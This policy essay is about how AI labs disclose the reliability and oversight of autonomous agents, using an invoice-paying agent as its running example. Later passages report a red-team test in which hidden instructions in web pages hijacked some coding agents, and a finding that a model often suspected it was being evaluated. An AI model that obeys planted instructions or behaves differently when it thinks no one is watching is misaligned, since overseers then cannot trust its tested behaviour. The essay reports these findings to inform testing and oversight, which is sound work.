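Anthropic warns in *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. It also advises customers to review high-stakes production changes personally. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but customers have to work out for themselves what else counts as sensitive or high-stakes.

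Default settings are also advice, and probably the advice customers follow most. Claude Code still starts with manual approval in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. When it runs in an automated script, it normally refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged approval in advance. But auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Six months earlier, Anthropic had described stopping to ask them as an important kind of oversight.

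Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter, and customers must follow it. It covers recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including credit, insurance, employment, medicine and law. Before anyone acts on such a recommendation, a person with suitable training and the authority to change it must review it. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* had limited these duties to consumer-facing uses.

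The policy makes an exception for some decisions that wholly favour the individual. For example, an insurer's agent may pay a claim in full without review, but a person must review a refusal or a reduced payment. This protects claimants, who suffer most from a wrong refusal. It doesn't protect the insurer from losing money on false claims, because the people who receive that money won't complain. An insurer that follows the policy should therefore also audit a sample of the claims its agent pays.

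The policy also exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. Under these rules, a company could let its agent pay a corporate supplier any sum without review, but the exemption isn't evidence that doing so is safe.

OpenAI relies more on limiting what its programming agent, Codex, can reach. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts without network access. On a user's own computer, it also works in a sandbox, which typically confines it to the current project, and an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask. In a newer mode called Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI designed this agent to block leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions that may be impossible to undo. Requests to operate other apps on the computer still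 go to the user.

OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode. In a March 2026 sample of work by OpenAI's own staff, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it. Including actions inside the sandbox, 99.93% went ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that these figures measure convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would bring both percentages to 100%. OpenAI tests safety separately, partly on synthetic cases, because its ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions.

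OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also prohibits customers from using ChatGPT agent to make decisions without human involvement in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure.

General advice about "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" is of little use to a customer, because Google and OpenAI each offer products that differ widely in autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that the chat assistants Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next instruction. But an agent that a company builds with Gemini Enterprise or OpenAI's AgentKit can start working when an email arrives and finish with nobody involved.

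Most of this advice concerns dangerous actions, but a company also needs to know about ordinary mistakes, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order.

### What labs leave out

Developers publish little about the safety of their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The largest share was missing for agents that companies use to automate business processes, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

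| Information about the agent | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the model alone isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to delete a database if it has access to a command line.

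The Index covers agents as of the end of 2025, and some developers will have published more since. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and corrections from the companies, so a company with a missing entry may still have run tests. Large customers might also get test results privately, but small ones have less bargaining power.

Filling in all the entries still wouldn't give a customer enough information to apply the checking rule. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight, including protections and testing, but a customer could read all of it without learning how often Claude Code misreads an invoice.

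### A level, a certificate or a score?

The simplest way for labs to present the missing information is as a single level of autonomy, such as one of the five user roles, but different scales can give the same agent very different levels. Suppose an agent writes and runs its own code but needs a person's approval at every step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would put it at the top level because it writes and runs new code, while the scale of user roles would put it well below the top because it needs constant approval.

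*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates to make such levels more trustworthy. The procedure in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has three steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
2. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
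3. If the agent behaves as the developer described, the outside body issues a certificate for that level.

A certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer has to renew it when any of these changes. A company that gives its invoice agent access to a new database would need to renew its certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster procedure. New models arrive every few months, so the certifying body could easily fall behind.

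The larger problem is that a certificate describes only how much an agent involves its user. An agent can ask for approval whenever it should and still propose the wrong payment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) suggests scoring an agent from its code, without running it. The scorer rates what actions the agent can take, what environment it works in, how freely its parts interact, when it must consult a person, and how well people can monitor it. Scoring this way is cheap, can't cause an accident, and can reveal risks before anyone uses the agent.

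In a trial, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user after starting. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers scored 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on the actions an agent can take, partly because developers add their own tools. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, because the invoice company most needs to know what the agent can do with its money.

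The method also requires access to the code. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 23 were fully closed, so their customers would have to trust a score from the developer or an outside inspector. And code inspection can't show how often the underlying model makes a mistake.

AI labs can give customers success rates for each kind of task, but these rates depend on the test. Carmakers handle the same problem with standard levels of driving automation, which take account of the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The levels also specify who takes over when the system can't continue. For an invoice agent, the conditions might include the languages, currencies and invoice formats that the lab tested, and the agent should hand anything else to a person.

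| Format | What the invoice company would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Single level | Roughly how much the agent involves people | What the agent can do, and how often it errs |
| Certificate | That an outsider has confirmed the level | Whether the payments are right |
| Code-based score | What the agent can reach and when it must ask | How often the model errs |
| Success rates by task | How often the agent handled test invoices correctly | Whether its own invoices are similar |
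| Tested conditions | Which invoices the results apply to | How the agent does on other invoices |

The last two formats, a success rate and a statement of conditions, are the most useful to customers and work best together. Customers who see only a success rate may apply it to everything, and they can't tell from the conditions alone whether the agent is any good.

### Why 50% success says little about 99%

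Using a widely cited measure of what agents can do, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this with the longest stretches that Claude Code works alone, about 42 minutes, and concluded that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. It acknowledged that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tests had no human involvement and no real consequences.

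A customer that needs 99% success can't work out a safe task length from the 50% figure. The table shows three invented agents that all complete five-hour tasks half the time.

| How the agent fails | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is equally likely in every minute of the task | 97 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The odds of success fall to a quarter whenever the length doubles | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |
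| As in the first row, but the agent also misunderstands 2% of tasks, however short | 90 minutes | None |

All three agents would have the same headline figure. For the agent in the first row, the chance of success on a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t ÷ 300), which is 99% at 4.3 minutes. The second agent can do tasks seven times as long with a 99% chance of success. The third never reaches 99%, because it fails even the shortest tasks 2% of the time.

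The 50% figure helps researchers track progress because it is much easier to measure than a 99% figure. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes many hundreds of tasks. But a lab that recommends an agent for unattended work should report the agent's success rate on the kinds of short, routine tasks it recommends the agent for, and how many of the failures anyone would notice.

### A sample disclosure

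The following is an illustration. The agent and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement to customers |
|---|---|
| Version | Invoice agent 3.1, tested in November 2026. These results lapse if the model, tools or instructions change. |
| What it can do | Read invoices, match them to orders, and pay suppliers |
| What it can't do | Add suppliers or change their bank details |
| When it always asks | Before paying an account that isn't on the supplier list |
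| Tested conditions | 5,000 typed invoices in English or German, each under $10,000 |
| Errors | 100 of 5,000, or 2.0% (95% confidence interval: 1.6% to 2.4%) |
| Errors that are hard to notice | 30 of the 100 also passed an automated comparison with the order and delivery receipt |
| Forgeries | The agent failed to flag 14 of 200 forged invoices with new bank details, or 7% (interval: 4% to 11%) |
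| Not tested | Handwritten invoices, credit notes, other languages, larger sums |
| Who tested it | The developer. An outside firm repeated the forgery test with its own examples. |
| What you need to decide | What a wrong payment would cost you, how soon you would notice it, and which payments a person should check |

The line on hard-to-notice errors could change a customer's decision. In the earlier example, if 95% of missed errors surface in time for a cheap fix, the clerk's check costs $3 and is worth $4.22, so the company should pay for it. But if the company already has software that runs the automated comparison, only 0.6% of invoices reach the clerk with an error. Assuming these errors cost no more than the ones the software catches, the check is then worth only $1.27, and the company can skip it.

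A company where only half of errors surface in time would draw the opposite conclusion from the same disclosure. Its check is worth about $12, even with the software. A lab that recommended "human review" or "full autonomy" to both companies would be wrong about one of them.

The forgeries need their own line because they are rare. Five thousand ordinary invoices might not include any, so the 2% error rate doesn't measure how often the agent misses them. The line is also a warning to the clerk not to assume that a payment is genuine just because the agent raised no concern.

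If labs worry that customers will treat 2% as a guarantee, they should state the conditions and the confidence interval next to the figure rather than withhold it.

### Should anyone require approval?

Better information might not be enough, since some customers will ignore it, which raises the question of whether governments should require a person to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction, and that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

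The experiment in which 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands supports the point about friction. But most of Anthropic's evidence on monitoring comes from programming, and the company concedes that oversight may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where work is harder to check.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They reviewed the risks and benefits of agents for 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people increase as users give up control. They found that several benefits, such as efficiency, also grow with autonomy, but saw no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy.

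Mitchell and colleagues point to a 1980 incident in which computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. Supporters of full autonomy reply that very capable AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

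Their argument is strong for weapons and weaker for office work, where mistakes do far less harm. Their review is qualitative, so it can't show how much risk each step towards autonomy adds. The argument also depends on what counts as a limit. A programming agent that writes code inside a sandbox all night seems to be within their limits, although it does what their scale lists under "fully autonomous".

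These two positions are compatible in many cases. People can let an agent work for hours in a sandbox without approving each action and still be in control, as long as someone can watch and stop it. Agents on live systems are harder cases because there may be no time to intervene, as at PocketOS. An inspector can also check much more easily whether an approval gate exists than whether somebody could have stopped the agent in time.

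A rule could avoid most of the friction by requiring approval only for a short list of consequential or irreversible actions. Labs already impose similar rules on their customers. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a decision to refuse someone a loan, but not each step Claude took to reach it. Mandating some approvals therefore seems reasonable, provided the list stays short enough for people to read what they approve.

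### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to give its customers instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and customers can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to keep and interpret logs. Much of the sample disclosure would belong in these instructions.

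Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

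Neither article applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as machinery.

A lab that only supplies the model is usually not the provider of the finished system. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. A bank that buys a credit-scoring agent from a software company would therefore get its instructions from the software company, which would rely partly on the lab's information.

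### Voluntary guidance

Singapore's IMDA framework is more specific to agents. It recommends telling users what an agent can do and decide, how it uses their data, what they must check themselves, and which person to contact if it malfunctions. Users should learn that they are dealing with an agent when they start using it, not only from a separate document. Where appropriate, they should also be able to set stricter approval limits than their organisation does. Staff who use agents in their own work also need training, including on common failures such as invented facts and endless loops.

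IMDA's example is Workday, which makes software for finance and human resources. Workday gives users of its internal agents factsheets that list what each agent can and can't do. Its recruitment agent, for example, can compare candidates with a job's requirements but can't decide whom to hire. The agent also explains its recommendations and notes any uncertainties. The factsheets describe the agent's action space clearly, but IMDA doesn't mention error rates in them. Even if the agent can't reject candidates, a manager needs to know how often it wrongly ranks a good one last.

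Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The second requirement would help customers, because they are more likely to notice an unfinished payment than one that an agent made by evading a limit. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and customers would still need test results to know how often its models comply.

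### Who should do the testing?

Labs have a commercial interest in wider autonomy, because an agent that works for hours without supervision is worth more to customers than one that keeps stopping. Anthropic, which decides which mode is the default, advertises that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than others. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

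Labs also have reason to be careful, since they could lose customers after a well-publicised accident. But this gives them little reason to disclose errors that nobody notices. Outside testing is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic's evidence for auto mode includes an example of it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack coding agents. The firm kept its 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while about 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode.

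Anthropic couldn't prepare its models for the scenarios because they were kept secret. But Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in an announcement of its own product. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which might have done better. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions. The 720 attempts repeat each of 72 scenarios ten times, so they aren't independent. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones.

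Customers would learn more from tests if the lab didn't pay for them directly or decide which results to publish. For example, several large buyers could share the cost of testing all the leading agents on the same invoices, and publish every result. The testers would need new invoices each time, because developers could train on the old ones.

Even an independent test may be a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model behave better. Suspicion probably matters less when testing whether an agent can read an invoice than when testing whether it respects a spending limit when nobody seems to be watching.

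Labs should therefore report how often a model's output referred to being tested, and add results from real use wherever customers agree to share them. Anthropic recommends that developers invest in monitoring agents after release, because tests before release can't show how people will use the agents. A customer can help by shadow running the agent on its own current invoices, which are real work and so look like it.
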